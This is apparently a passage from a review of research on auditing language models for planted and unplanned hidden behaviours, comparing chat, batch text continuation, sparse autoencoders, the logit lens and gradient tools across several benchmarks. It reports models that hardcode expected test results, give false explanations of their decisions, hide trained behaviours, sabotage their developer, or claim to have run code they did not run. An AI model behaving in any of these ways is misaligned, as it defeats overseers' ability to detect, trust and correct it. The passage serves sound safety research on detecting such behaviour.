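In the batch versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once. Without that help, the agent rarely used the same techniques. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that technique was available.

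#### Documents and demonstrations

Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents. Batched text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models, while gains were modest or absent on models trained on demonstrations. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of document-trained models and 22.2% on the hardest group of demonstration-trained models.

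A likely reason is that a document-trained model has learned to write text that describes its behaviour, so asking it to continue raw text, the format it was trained on, can elicit that description. A model trained on demonstrations has learned to act in a certain way without training on descriptions of that behaviour. The 58.0% figure therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of the two kinds of model. A behaviour that emerged from rewards or preference data would probably be more like one learned from demonstrations, since few developers train models on descriptions of the models' faults.

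#### White-box tools

White-box tools also helped mainly with the easier models. On the document-trained models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the harder half of the benchmark, their average was more than three percentage points lower than that of chat alone.

They could still make a large difference in individual cases. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users mentioned specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. When it could also read sparse-autoencoder features, it noticed several related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. However, two of the batch techniques succeeded in 15 runs without access to activations.

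#### Evidence that the agent misreads

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's guesses. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this cheating.

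Extra evidence can also distract the agent. It identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 when it could read summaries of standard test conversations. But the same summaries raised its successes from 17 to 41 on a model that defers to mistaken users. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

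These results depend on the auditor as well as the tools, and a more capable agent might need less help from them. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reached 59% with the same kind of agent. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for text continuation, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

The benchmark is also more lenient than a real audit, because the agent gets ten guesses and is told that there is something to find. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

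### Pando and the elicitation confounder

An auditor who succeeds with a white-box tool may have found something that a few good questions to the model would also have revealed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. Their benchmark controls how much an auditor can learn by asking.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. Each copy learned a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might be to do so when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The copies fall into three groups:

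- faithful models, which also learned to explain their decisions by citing the true rule
- unfaithful models, which learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields
- silent models, which learned only to answer yes or no

The auditor gets ten inputs with the audited model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output on those inputs. One language model infers a rule from this material, and another applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions matched the audited model's decisions.

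| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | Silent | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

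The gradient methods measure how much a small change in the representation of a field would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". The logit lens converts activations in the middle of the network directly into predicted words, and circuit tracing follows contributions from feature to feature through the layers.

When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. Otherwise, the gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools made almost no difference. Because each auditor got only one kind of extra information, the table doesn't show whether gradients would help an auditor who already had a faithful explanation.

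#### How much a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any tool can contribute. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. For auditors who make the best possible use of what they have,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor could already work out. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions. A gain of 5 percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, so even a small amount of new information could in principle account for gains like those in the table. Real auditors don't use their evidence perfectly, so a tool can also help them by restating what they already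 had.

One baseline was a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and let them vote. It scored 77.1% for the silent models and 78.5% for the unfaithful ones, close to the gradient methods, although it used no tool. It did have an advantage, because it was built on the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree. Still, an auditor who analysed the ten decisions better may have been able to get part of what the gradients supplied from those decisions alone.

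Gradients helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields in each inferred rule on a scale where 100% means naming every relevant field and no others. For the silent models, the auditor scored 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% without a tool. The auditor also had to work out thresholds, such as a risk above 70, and gradients helped less with that.

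#### Encoded fields and used fields

Zhong and colleagues then examined why the other tools failed. For 80 of the models, they calculated how much of the variation in a tool's scores came from which field it was scoring, and how much more came from whether the model's rule used that field. With the logit lens, the field's identity accounted for 47% of the variation, and whether the rule used the field accounted for another 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

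The logit lens therefore mostly detected fields that the network encoded, whether or not it used them, while relevance patching mainly detected the fields the network used.

A coding agent searched for better tools, trying 78 variants in about 25 hours. It raised accuracy by only one to two points over relevance patching, mostly by combining and presenting existing information better.

### The same behaviour installed in seven ways

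*AuditBench* suggests that the training method affects how easily auditors find a behaviour, but it doesn't control for how strongly each model shows that behaviour. A model that praises the user in every answer is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally, whatever tool the auditor uses. Szablewski and colleagues separated the effect of the training method from the effect of strength by matching how strongly the models showed the behaviour.

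Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in two small open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights. The quirks are false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model, using demonstrations, documents or DPO pairs, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, integrated DPO, they repeated the preference training that had originally produced the OLMo model, after changing part of its data to fit the quirk. This is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident.

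They matched the versions as follows:

1. They asked each version a fixed set of questions that should bring out the quirk, such as questions about food, and had another model count how many answers showed it.
2. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the seven versions had similar rates.
3. They checked the rates on new questions. Nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the integrated one.
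4. They checked that the quirk rarely appeared elsewhere. On unrelated questions the average rate was 0.14%.
5. They gave ordinary samples of each version's answers to an investigator that didn't know the quirk. It could often guess the submarine quirk in the OLMo versions trained on documents, so the researchers left those out of the main comparison.

After this matching, differences in how often a tool reveals the quirk should mostly reflect how the quirk got into the model.

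#### What preference training and distillation hide

The main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that didn't know the quirk tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. The table gives the average success rates.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
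| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained with added DPO | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score in nearly every comparison, both with the oracle and with steering by activation differences. The logit lens was an exception for the Italian-food quirk. The ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect in the cake models, which suggests that the differences between methods aren't just random variation between training runs.

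For distillation, Szablewski and colleagues trained a student on a quirky teacher's ordinary answers. They always used a student from the other model family, to avoid subliminal learning. They suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training data leaves a trace in the model along with the quirk. The teacher expresses the quirk in its normal style, so a student can learn the quirk without the trace. This would also fit the case of the cat-loving student, which was trained on lists of numbers, far from a model's normal output, and whose preference was easy to read.

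The 16.3% figure combines widely varying results. Depending on the quirk and the model family, distillation lowered the success rate by 5.3 to 55.0 points. Every student had a different architecture from its teacher, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in the more common case where a developer distils a model into a smaller one of the same family.

#### The disagreement over mixed data

In Minder and colleagues' tests, mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace even at one unrelated sample for every ten relevant ones. Szablewski and colleagues mixed equal numbers of each and got inconsistent results. In eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing substantially lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four.

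Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong, which may explain part of the disagreement. Without that adjustment, diluting the data can weaken the behaviour, as it did in the smallest Llama model that Minder and colleagues tested, and a weaker behaviour would leave a fainter trace. Szablewski and colleagues also used smaller models than most of the earlier ones and measured legibility mainly with a different tool. Mixing tended to lower scores on the logit lens, which is closer to the earlier method, although many scores were too low to compare. These results don't refute the original finding, but they don't justify assuming that a mixed model is always harder to audit.

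### Damage from narrow training

Training a model on one narrow task can also make it worse at everything else. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that this damage distorts the results of audits. They propose checking three things before using a model organism:

- **The behaviour.** The model should show it when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
- **General ability.** The model should know as much and chat as well as the original.
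- **Naturalness.** Its reasoning and activations on unrelated prompts should look like the original's.

Many models in earlier studies fail some of these checks. Two of the cake-baking models from *The Model Organism Lottery* both showed the quirk in about 71% of answers, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The silent Pando models that Wang and colleagues checked kept 85.7% of the original model's score on a chat test and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. In one example, the silent model wrote nothing when asked for a reason. A silent model trained with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning was much closer to the original.

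This affects how to read the Pando results, because questioning looks less useful when a model has lost the ability to explain itself. The damage may also have weakened the logit lens. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models and found that the lens improved most in those that had recovered the most knowledge and chat ability. Changes in the models' results on checks of these abilities accounted for an additional 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the lens also tended to work better in those with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

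Narrow training can bias a test of a white-box tool in either direction, because it leaves a trace that helps the tool and does damage that seems to hinder it.

#### A test with biased medical models

Wang and colleagues also trained their own models to give biased answers to medical questions. One group, for example, tended to recommend low doses for Asian patients. An agent then audited 163 of these models and did best on those whose explanations mentioned the patient's race, sex or age (rank correlation 0.79). This is the elicitation confounder again, since an auditor can find such a bias by reading the model's answers.

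The link between damage to a model's abilities and how easily its bias could be detected was less consistent here. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical knowledge showed more of it under a white-box tool related to the logit lens. Among models with the sex bias, those that were better at chat showed less. These are all correlations across models that differ in other ways, so they don't establish that damage causes the differences.

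To reduce damage, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

where W₀ are the original weights, W₁ the trained ones and q a number between 0 and 1. In one model biased by age, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and weakened clearly only at 0.6 and below. They advise against mixing in general chat data, which made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their models' activations already looked natural without it, so mixing had no trace to remove. The advice may not suit models trained on documents, which often do have such a trace.

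### From planted to unplanned behaviour

Auditors of commercial models look for behaviours that nobody meant to train, such as the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours also helps them find unintended ones.

Unplanned behaviours may be harder to find than planted ones because they usually come from broad training, which may leave a fainter trace, as the results for integrated DPO suggest. Those results come from models with about a billion weights and harmless quirks, and the change affected only one stage of training. Unplanned behaviours may also be easier to find, since the models in *AuditBench* had extra training not to admit their behaviour, and many unplanned faults show up in ordinary use, as the flattery did.

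Some results come from developers auditing their own models. Anthropic reports that its agent also found an unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, a tendency for conversations to drift towards what the company calls "spiritual bliss". *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's procedure on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Including harmless models makes this a better test for false alarms than *AuditBench*, but two are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about models that are.

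Shenoy and colleagues tested more directly whether their adapter depends on a behaviour being new. The adapter normally learns from one original model and then reports what later fine-tuning has added. In that setup, models described two *AuditBench* behaviours in 22% and 26% of their answers. When the behaviours were already in the original model before the adapter was trained, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, still above the zero measured without the adapter. An auditor of a finished commercial model would face something more like the second setup.

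#### Testing how quickly a model learns a behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply one method to both planted and unplanned behaviours. They reason that a model which already has a tendency should need less training to show it openly:

1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
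2. The auditor fine-tunes a small, randomly chosen share of the weights on these examples, usually for 100 steps. With large models, this is a share of the weights in a LoRA correction.
3. The auditor scores how strongly the model then shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divides this by the score after training all the adjustable weights.
4. The auditor repeats the test with other models, or with behaviours that nobody suspects, for comparison.

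A model learns nothing when the share of weights is too small, but any model can learn the behaviour once the share is large enough.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five models with planted behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights did distinguish them. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original model, using examples related to the planted behaviour but not identical to it.

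They chose two unplanned behaviours that other researchers had already found. One is that Gemma 3 27B can express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15–25% of the adjustable weights brought this out fully in Gemma, but not in two comparison models from other families. Teaching Gemma to express distress also took a smaller share of weights than teaching it to answer in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds.

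The other case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights, the model reached 64% of its full score for this behaviour and 0% for lashing out in anger or recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that trigger the false claims, but none that trigger the other two behaviours.

The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result because the Gemma test used both other models and other behaviours as comparisons. Safety training usually discourages the two comparison behaviours in the Qwen test, which may be why the model learned them slowly. Kane and colleagues could rule this out by running the same test on a model that doesn't make false claims about code. They haven't measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and an auditor can use it only for behaviours that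 someone already suspects.
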